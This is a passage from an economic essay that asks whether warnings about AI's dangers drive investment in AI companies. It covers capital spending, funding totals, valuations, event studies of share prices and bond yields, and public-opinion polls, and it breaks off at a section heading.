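None of these counts include the largest sums, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build their own data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that the four spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion by adding SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. A July estimate of nearly $800 billion by the data company FactSet includes finance leases and customers' prepayments (EconoTimes, *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision*, 2026). Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud business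 accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

Profits used to cover these bills easily. The four companies' free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell from $209 billion in the year ending September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. They have borrowed to make up the difference. The Bank of England expects large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

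Adding the bonds to the capital spending would count some money twice, because the bonds help pay for that spending. Venture funding also overlaps with capital spending. Amazon can invest a dollar in Anthropic, Anthropic can use it to rent Amazon's computers, and Amazon can then spend the same dollar on a new data centre.

### What the dates can show

Private investment in AI nearly doubled in 2021, before ChatGPT and the best-known warnings about AI, at a time when investors were investing heavily in start-ups of all kinds. AI investment fell in 2022 and again in 2023, when it was at its lowest since 2020. The open letter and the extinction statement, the most famous warnings, both came out in 2023, so critics who say that fear brings in money have to explain why investment fell that year.

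The critics have a reasonable explanation. Interest rates had risen, and start-ups in every field were struggling to raise money. The total also doesn't show the boom in generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, which includes the companies the critics have in mind. The 2024 edition of Stanford's index found that private investment in generative AI rose about eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT explains that rise at least as well as the warnings do, and Microsoft's reported $10 billion deal with OpenAI came two months before the open letter.

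The warnings of 2023 did not cause the peak of 2021 or Microsoft's deal, because both came first. The order of events can't show whether the warnings contributed to the much larger boom two years later, because investors might have taken that long to act on them. Yearly totals also can't separate what happened in February from what happened in June.

Revenue growth fits the investment of 2025 and 2026 better. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current sales scaled up to a full year, went from $1 billion in December 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $47 billion in May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Investment rose alongside revenue, but the causation runs both ways, because investors' money paid for the computing used to build the models that earned the revenue.

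Revenue cannot explain the earlier investments. In autumn 2023 Amazon and Google promised Anthropic a combined total of up to $6 billion, but in January 2024 Anthropic's annualised revenue was only $87 million. The two companies were paying for the prospect of powerful AI, or for a customer that would rent their computers. This is good evidence that the prospect of powerful AI attracts investment ahead of sales, but it does not show whether the perceived danger made that prospect more attractive to investors.

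AI start-ups raised less money each quarter in 2026 as the warnings became more alarming, but the decline reflects the timing of a few enormous deals and is very little evidence of what investors felt. Start-ups raised $242 billion in the first quarter, roughly $145 billion in the second and $102 billion in the third. OpenAI and Anthropic account for the whole decline. OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $30 billion in the first quarter, by KPMG's count, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second. The other AI companies raised about $90 billion, $80 billion and $102 billion over the three quarters. By the third quarter Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public instead, and no company raised more than $5 billion privately.

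### Companies that warn and companies that do not

OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, or 43% of all the money start-ups raised worldwide. Adding $20 billion for xAI, whose owner has warned of AI's dangers for over a decade, and $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence brings the total for companies associated with warnings about AI to about $240 billion.

| Recipients | Money, January to September 2026 |
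|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence | About $240 billion of private funding |
| All other AI start-ups | About $250 billion of private funding |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | More than $515 billion of capital spending |

The first group received roughly a quarter of the money, ignoring overlaps, but the division is crude. Moving Google's spending into the first group, because Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, signed the extinction statement, would raise the group's share to about 37%. Removing OpenAI, because Sam Altman has mostly been cheerful when raising money, would cut it to about 12%.

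The second group includes many companies whose products are unlikely to frighten anyone. Of the private investment Quid recorded in 2025, $143 billion went to AI models, infrastructure, research and governance. Another $32 billion went to companies that manage data, $12 billion to medical AI and about $4 billion to legal software. That year 3,499 AI companies received their first funding. Sixteen companies raised at least $1 billion each in the second quarter of 2026, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun.

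Chips and data centres have also attracted huge amounts of money. In the third quarter of 2026, start-ups in each of three sectors (data centres, semiconductors and energy) raised a combined $10 billion or more. SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, sold $26.5 billion of shares in July, The Straits Times reported. Some suppliers find money harder to get. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) cites an analysis of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Its bonds yield 15% because lenders are worried about getting their money back, while its business needs borrowing costs closer to 6%.

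The theory that warnings about AI's dangers attract investment does not explain bond purchases well. Shareholders gain if AI turns out to be very powerful, but bondholders receive the same interest either way. A warning can therefore make a bond less attractive but hardly more attractive. Investors are nevertheless lending the cloud companies hundreds of billions of dollars, presumably because Microsoft and Google can repay them from very profitable businesses.

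Those companies also explain their spending to shareholders in commercial terms. Fitzgerald counts how often they mention "superintelligence" when presenting their quarterly results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google in October 2026. Amazon justified its budget with an extravagant sales forecast, predicting that its cloud business would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and take in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years.

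A defender of the fear theory could say that warnings from a few labs make all AI look powerful, so companies that never warn benefit too. The labs' suppliers, such as Nvidia, could also benefit. OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle in 2025, and if fear helped OpenAI raise the money, it also helped pay for Oracle's data centres.

But if every AI company gains from a warning, as the spillover argument holds, then the company that issues it has little reason to accept the embarrassment, and nobody can test the claim by comparing companies. The sums also make it hard to believe that the labs' fundraising drives the rest of the investment. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on computing in all of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, while the four cloud companies spent about $114 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of that year alone. Much of that construction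 is for the labs' future needs, but much is also for other customers and the cloud companies' own products.

Safe Superintelligence remains the best example for the other side. Its $5 billion round tied with Databricks's as the largest private round of the third quarter. Databricks sells data software to thousands of businesses, but Safe Superintelligence had nothing to sell when it raised its earlier rounds. Some investors will fund a company for the prospect of superintelligence alone, although $5 billion is about 1% of what AI start-ups raised in those nine months.

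### What buyers paid for a dollar of sales

For most of the boom, Anthropic's sales grew faster than its valuation. If fear or grand promises were driving up the price of AI companies, their valuations should have grown faster than their sales.

| Company and date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | $4 billion (July) | 46 |
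| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |

The July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). The first ratio is somewhat too high, since sales grew between July and September, but the decline is too large for that to matter. Between September 2025 and May 2026 Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold and its sales about twelvefold. Investors also paid more per dollar of sales for OpenAI in March than they had for Anthropic in February, although Anthropic warned more and was growing faster. A premium for fear would have pushed the other way. (One pair of deals proves little, and OpenAI has a far better-known product.)

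Twenty-two times sales is still a high price. How fast Anthropic would have to grow to justify it depends on the return a buyer wants and on how profitable the company becomes. Suppose the buyer wants 10% a year for five years. A company worth $1.5 trillion must then grow to

1.5 × 1.1⁵ ≈ $2.42 trillion.

Suppose also that investors by then value Anthropic like a large, established technology company, at 25 times its yearly profit. It would then need a yearly profit of about $97 billion. If it kept 25 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it would need sales of about $387 billion, slightly less than Google's parent company took in during 2025. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. For simplicity, it ignores any new shares that Anthropic might issue.

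| Years allowed | Profit per dollar of sales | Sales needed | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 cents | $387 billion | 42% |
| 10 | 25 cents | $623 billion | 25% |
| 5 | 10 cents | $966 billion | 71% |

Growth of 42% a year for five years is rare at this size but doesn't require AGI. Amazon is forecasting about the same growth for its cloud business over the next two years. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, estimated in June that 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and that its net revenue retention was at least 140%, meaning that customers who spent $100 one year spend at least $140 the next, after subtracting those who leave. Existing customers alone would bring sales to about $360 billion if that continued for five years, though it almost certainly won't, because customers cannot keep raising their budgets by 40% a year. Still, $387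 billion is less than 1% of what the world pays its workers, so Anthropic could reach it by selling AI that does a small part of many jobs. The 71% in the last row would be much harder to reach without something close to AGI.

Profit is therefore the main uncertainty, and Anthropic was not profitable when it sold its shares. Fortune reported from a securities filing of 2 November that the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by about 144% from the first to the second.

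The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter and almost $42 billion in 2025, up from about $8.3 billion in 2024. Most of the third-quarter loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, the right to exchange the notes for shares did too, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. A similar charge probably explains the 2025 loss, since Anthropic spent only about $6.8 billion on computing that year. The Information reported that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $4.3 billion, and that more than half of this loss came from a comparable charge.

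Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than thirteen years of sales at its late-2026 rate, so it needs rapid growth just to pay its suppliers. An investor who bought in at a $1.5 trillion valuation was betting that demand for Claude would keep multiplying. Someone could make that bet from the sales figures alone, though expecting AGI would have made it easier.

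### Money raised on the warning itself

Charities and research groups that try to reduce the danger of AI raise money directly on that danger, and critics accuse them of having an even stronger motive to frighten people than the companies have. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing in Techdirt, calls their work "Panic-as-a-Business". She argues that Altman at least has a product, whereas for people like Eliezer Yudkowsky the panic is both the product and the source of income. Her main financial evidence concerns the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of 2023. Elon Musk gave it $10 million at its launch in 2015, and his foundation supplied €3.5 million of its €4 million budget for 2021.

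That budget excludes the institute's largest gift by far. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute a holding of another cryptocurrency, which it sold for about $665 million. Few gifts to the field have come close to that size. The most important regular donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a 2023 survey of the field's funding on the website LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety that year and about $336 million in total since it began. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who backed DeepMind and Anthropic, is another large donor. Much of this money pays for technical research rather than public warnings.

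Nobody publishes a complete yearly total of grants to safety groups, but a rough estimate is enough for a comparison with company investment. If all other donors together matched Open Philanthropy in 2023, safety groups received about $92 million, and private investors put about 1,100 times as much into AI companies. If the other donors gave five times as much as Open Philanthropy, the ratio was still about 380 to 1. In 2021, Buterin's gift alone brings the ratio down to about 220 to 1. Private investment in AI more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, so grants would have had to grow as much to keep the ratio the same.

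Fear of AI can raise money, but on its own it has raised very little by the industry's standards. The comparison is somewhat unfair because grants pay no return. Still, it suggests that when a company that warns about AI's dangers raises billions, most of that money is invested for the return.

Weiss-Blatt is right that the groups have a conflict of interest. A charity whose donors fear extinction would find it hard to announce that the danger had passed. But the same is true of any organisation funded to work on a problem, including a cancer charity. Yudkowsky's history also fits badly with the idea that his warnings were a business plan. He started his institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence, and began warning against it years before there was much money in either. Researchers who know enough to work on AI safety can usually earn far more at the companies they worry about.

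The donors' investments give critics a better argument. Moskovitz and Tallinn both put money into Anthropic's first funding round, so two of the main backers of AI safety stood to gain if a company known for safety became valuable. Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a non-profit. Such sums mattered to a young lab, although by 2026 the four cloud companies were spending about $30 million on buildings and equipment every twenty minutes.

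## What market studies show about how investors respond

Share prices show how investors react to a particular warning better than yearly funding totals do, because traders reprice a company within minutes of learning something new about it. Economists study these reactions with event studies, which compare how a share price moved after a piece of news with how it would probably have moved anyway.

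### How an event study works

Researchers usually judge a share against the wider market. They take its daily returns from before the event and fit a line that predicts them from the market's return on the same day. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of companies that newly qualified for certain share indices, fits the line to the period from 250 to 30 trading days before each event. The abnormal return is whatever the line fails to predict:

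AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

R is the share's actual return, Rm is the market's return, a is the share's usual daily drift, and b is how strongly the share moves with the market.

On Monday 14 September 2026, for example, Nvidia closed down 3.3% and a Nasdaq index fund fell 0.5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Suppose that a is 0.1% and b is 1.8, which are invented but plausible values for a volatile chip company. The line then predicts a return of 0.1 + 1.8 × (−0.5) = −0.8%, and the abnormal return is

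−3.3 − (−0.8) = −2.5%.

The market's decline accounts for about a quarter of Nvidia's fall, though that share depends heavily on the benchmark. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) put the Nasdaq's fall at 1%, which would shrink the abnormal return to −1.6%.

One company's abnormal return on one day is weak evidence, because a chip maker's shares often beat or miss the prediction by 2% for no obvious reason. Researchers therefore add up the abnormal returns over several days and average them across many events, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out. Even then, an abnormal return doesn't show that the event caused it, as *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) points out.

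### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

Nvidia's fall that Monday is the closest thing to a market test of the September warnings. Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown the Saturday before, and Sam Altman and other AI leaders had quickly backed the call. Shares fell first in Asia, and Barreiro (2026), in *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down*, linked the drop to the executives' talk of threats to humanity. But Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported from New York that some of the largest AI companies rose. The table's figures for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet are from Monday morning.

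| Company | Role in AI | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Invests in OpenAI | −13% |
| ASML | Makes machines that produce chips | −6% |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | −3.3% |
| Amazon | Rents out computing and invests in Anthropic | −1.6% |
| Meta | Builds models and data centres | +1.4% |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing and invests in OpenAI | +1.6% |
| Alphabet | Owns Google, which does both | Almost +2% |

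Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, had an explanation that doesn't involve extinction. If AI progress slows, the cloud companies can stop building data centres and keep the cash, while the companies that sell them chips lose orders. Most of the table fits this. It fits the idea that danger signals power much less well, since investors who took the warnings as proof of what the labs had built should have bid up SoftBank, and they did the opposite. (Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI and rose, but OpenAI matters far less to its value.)

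Several other things could have moved prices that day. Roytburg notes that oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and traders increasingly expected interest rates to rise. Luria himself doubted that the labs would slow down.

Nvidia's shares have fallen just as much on doubts about profit. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, reports that they dropped 3.5% in August 2025, while those of the software company Palantir dropped nearly 10%. The declines followed a report by MIT researchers that 95% of companies saw no return from generative AI, and a warning from Altman of a bubble.

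### What moves AI shares

Studies that cover many events mostly find that investors respond to products and their possible effects on other companies' sales. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records of paid requests to more than four hundred AI models between January 2024 and April 2026. They called a company exposed to AI if its share price tended to rise when AI use grew quickly. Around new releases from the leading labs, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. After adjustments for company size and other standard influences, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant. Releases from other developers had less effect. An earlier study they cite found that, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, there was a gap of about 5% between companies whose work generative AI could do and those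 whose work it could not.

Announcing an investment in AI seems to help a company's stock returns much less. In *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, Kurter and Bhatti examined 138 such announcements by 53 large British companies from 2019 to 2023 and found only a marginal effect on returns.

Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, looked for days when the shares of major American AI companies all became unusually volatile while other industries stayed calm, and then checked what had happened. The causes she lists are acquisitions, new products, new versions of existing products, and regulation. She does not list warnings of catastrophe, though a warning that led to regulation could have had an indirect effect.

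Fear that AI will replace particular businesses does move share prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measures abnormal returns over three days around 24 February 2026, when investors were working out which businesses AI agents might replace. Trading roughly doubled both in companies that sell technology services and in the comparison group, but prices fell most sharply among the companies whose revenue was most at risk. The study is small and exploratory, but it suggests that investors can distinguish a threat to a particular business from general excitement about AI.

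*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Yanhui Shen, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of bad news about AI. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI's risks from 2016 to 2025 and sorted their themes into the seven categories of a standard list. Four categories had enough distinct coverage to produce a daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. For each, Shen tested whether shares that tend to rise with such news earn different returns from shares that tend to fall.

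Only the misinformation category was reliably linked to returns. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for the usual influences. The label is misleading because the peaks in this category mostly came from news about AI laws and voluntary safety commitments. Shen concludes that investors were probably responding to how clear government policy was. The study produced no measure for the category that covers AI systems failing or escaping control, so it can't show whether investors care about that risk.

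### How to test an extinction warning

No published study isolates the effect of extinction warnings on share prices. Even the September statements combined danger with a call to slow down.

In theory, different fears about AI should affect the price of AI shares differently. According to *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), people who worry that AI will take their income have a reason to buy AI shares as insurance, since the shares would pay well if AI caused their wages to collapse. This demand raises the price. The risk of extinction partly offsets that increase, because the futures with the most powerful AI are also those in which there may be nobody left to collect the returns. Fear of unemployment could therefore lead people to buy AI shares even if fear of extinction could not.

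A proper study would list every public warning by a lab's leaders and discard those that coincided with a product launch, a financial report or a funding round. It would group calls for a slowdown separately. It would then compare the lab's abnormal returns after the remaining warnings with its abnormal returns after hopeful statements by the same people and on randomly chosen days. If fear attracts investment, a lab's shares should do better after the warnings than after the hopeful statements.

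Until 2026, nobody could have measured well how investors in OpenAI and Anthropic responded to warnings about AI, because neither company had a daily share price. Studying the share prices of companies that owned stakes in them would not have helped much. If a stake in Anthropic made up 5% of another company's value, a 1% rise in Anthropic's value would raise that company's value by only 0.05%.

Anthropic's stock market listing removes this obstacle, but a study would still need many warnings. Suppose the daily abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points. The average over 25 warnings would then have a standard error of 2 ÷ √25 = 0.4 points, so researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8% or more. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 0.8% is $12 billion, so researchers who found no effect could easily have missed a benefit worth billions of dollars.

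### What interest rates should show

Bond prices can help test whether investors expect AI to transform or end the world. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that either expectation should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years have little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates.

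In a common textbook version of this argument, the real rate is roughly

r = ρ + γg + p,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and economists often set it at 2. With impatience of 0.5% and growth of 1%, the rate is 2.5%.

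| What savers expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 1% growth, no extinction risk | 2.5% |
| 5% growth, no extinction risk | 10.5% |
| 1% growth, 1% yearly chance of extinction | 3.5% |
| 1% growth, 3% yearly chance of extinction | 5.5% |

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that investors either thought such AI was decades away or were badly wrong. If the first is true, investors could invest heavily in AI without expecting either AGI or extinction soon.

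The test is better at detecting hopes of explosive growth than fear. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years is equivalent to a little over 1% a year. Even if every saver in the world adopted it, interest rates would rise by only about one percentage point, and ordinary economic news can move them that much. The 5% yield of September 2026, for example, was not adjusted for inflation, and rising oil prices were making investors expect more inflation at the time.

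The test also can't distinguish hope from fear, because both raise interest rates. People may not save as the formula assumes, either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Someone who expects AI to produce expensive new treatments for ageing, for example, might save more to afford them. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) adds that households may compete to acquire wealth before such AI arrives, which could be a separate reason for rates to rise well in advance.

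### Bond yields around new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this argument with an event study. The 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If each release had made investors expect faster growth or a higher chance of extinction, yields on long-term government bonds should have risen.

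Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured the yields around those. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, the declines were larger than chance would easily produce, but in a 30-day window they were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

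They also divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast for AGI's arrival moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17. On the simplest reading, good news about AI led investors to lower either their forecast of annual consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points per release, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

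This is hard to reconcile with the idea that new models frighten investors. But the declines add up to something implausible. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University calculates that the releases of 2023 and 2024 alone would have cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 3 percentage points. Investors would have had to believe beforehand that the chance was at least 3% a year, which does not fit the low long-term rates that started the debate.

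Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 models, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about a tenth of a point around the releases of closed models and rose by about as much around those of open ones. Across all 47, the effect was close to zero. Since the two kinds of model use similar technology, he suspects that investors may care about who will profit from AI, or that something unrelated to AI explains the pattern. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results to their own when they added Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models, so the disagreement isn't settled.

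Yields can also fall while investors become more optimistic. AI may enrich people who already save a lot, who then buy more bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that the falling yields need not mean lower hopes for growth. One proposed reason is that faster growth would make it easier for the American government to repay its debts, making its bonds safer. But corporate bond yields fell too, and the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed.

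Andrews and Farboodi also found little unusual movement in Nvidia's shares or in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, around the same releases. This side result may matter more to the dispute over fear, because if even a new model barely moves Nvidia's shares on average, a warning without a new model probably moves them less. The result doesn't contradict the 1.7% gap that Borri and colleagues found, since two groups of companies can diverge while the overall market barely moves.

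### Paying for the label

Investors sometimes pay for words alone. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau showed in 2001 that companies that added ".com" to their names during the internet boom gained about 74% in abnormal returns over ten days, whether or not they did much business online.

AI seems to have a milder version of this effect. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups that were described as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the business in about 40% of them. It also found that AI start-ups raised 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other software companies. Some of the 40% had not exaggerated, because data websites had given them the label. The companies that did use AI may also have deserved the extra money.

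Kris Shen's *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025) measures how much managers and analysts talk about AI on listed companies' conference calls. Shen argues that AI's opportunities lead investors to accept lower future returns, and so pay more for shares today, while uncertainty about regulation leads them to demand higher returns, and so pay less. A company that emphasizes the danger of AI could therefore lower its own share price if investors take the talk as a sign that regulation is coming.

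Regulators call false claims about AI "AI washing". In March 2024 the American securities regulator fined the investment adviser Delphia $225,000 for falsely saying that it used clients' data in an AI system to pick investments. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping start-up Nate, with defrauding its investors of more than $42 million. They allege that he said AI completed customers' purchases automatically, while hundreds of workers in a Philippine call centre did it by hand.

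These cases support the claim that the promise of AI attracts investment, sometimes even when the promise is false. They are not evidence that fear of AI does, because Delphia and Nate promised useful AI rather than dangerous AI.

### What investors and executives say

Fund managers' stated worries about AI are about losing money. In Bank of America's monthly survey for October 2025, 54% said AI shares were in a bubble. A month later, 45% named an AI bubble as the biggest unlikely but serious risk to markets. Many held the shares anyway, which fits fear of missing out better than fear of the technology.

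Paul Gompers and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020), and 47% of the firms called the management team the most important factor in choosing an investment. This is consistent with Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati raising billions before they had products. The survey predates the AI boom, and neither it nor Bank of America's survey included a question about whether talk of extinction had made investors keener to invest. Investors might also not admit, or not know, that a frightening essay had impressed them.

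In January 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the podcast *No Priors* that constant talk of the end of the world was scaring people out of investments that would make AI safer and more useful. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September he called predictions of doom "hurtful". Huang sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, so he hears directly from the people who decide how much to spend. He also loses sales if they spend less, and Nvidia's enormous growth during years of warnings suggests that any effect of alarm on investment has been small.

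In *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Hong (2026) reports that Huang also put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and said that AI leaders who give such warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". But if he is right that alarm scares investors off, those leaders are unlikely to be doing it to raise money.

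## How afraid the public is, and what fear does

Ordinary people matter to AI companies as customers, voters and, since Anthropic's listing, possible shareholders. Fear could bring in money or drive it away through any of these roles.

### What people fear

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has hardly changed since, although among adults under 30 it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. ChatGPT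 became popular at about the time the extinction warnings began, so the overall trend can't show which of them worried people.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked its question in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). The median level of concern across all 25 countries was 34%, and South Korea's was 16%. Italians were about as worried as Americans, though Italy attracts very little AI investment.

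Particular fears are harder to compare because pollsters word their questions so differently. Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,397 adults in March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a second Quinnipiac poll with the same title followed in September. Politico polled more than 2,000 adults, also in September, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June.

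| Subject | What the pollster asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Effect on the number of US jobs over 20 years | 71% expect fewer | Pew Research Center |
| Jobs | Effect on the number of US jobs over 10 years | 79% expect fewer | Gallup |
| Own job | Whether AI may make it obsolete (employed adults) | 30% concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll, March |
| Misuse or rogue AI | Which is more worrying | 52% people misusing AI, 33% AI acting on its own | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
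| Extinction | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Extinction | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" | Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026), on the Politico poll |
| Extinction | Whether AI is likely to cause it | 27% say it is | Jain |

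More people expect job losses than any other harm from AI, and more worry about misuse than about AI acting on its own. The figure for extinction ranges from 27% to 73%, depending on the question. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still be somewhat concerned about it. When pollsters ask about jobs and control in the same way, the results are similar. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers.

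Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't rank it among their top issues. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI extinction likely, and 25% thought so but didn't name AI as one of their two most important issues. So only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who named AI.

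The warnings of September 2026 did little to change general opinion of AI. In March, 55% of the people Quinnipiac surveyed thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and at the end of September 53% did. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), and in October 64% told the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute, that it was developing too fast. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that the message was old and that people had finally become scared enough to believe it. That may be true of extinction, which neither pair of polls measured before and after the warnings, but the polls don't show a similar change in how people feel about AI overall.

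### Whether people believe the warnings

In Politico's September poll, 26% of Americans said that AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public mostly believes the warnings, but this slightly overstates the result, because the other 74% will include people who weren't sure. A person could also agree with Serazio that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. But only a minority called the warnings a stunt, even though Anthropic was about to sell shares.

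Trust in the speakers doesn't explain this result. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. People may still believe an executive they distrust when he says something damaging about his own product.

Executives are not very persuasive messengers, though. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), researchers told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

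### The distraction experiments

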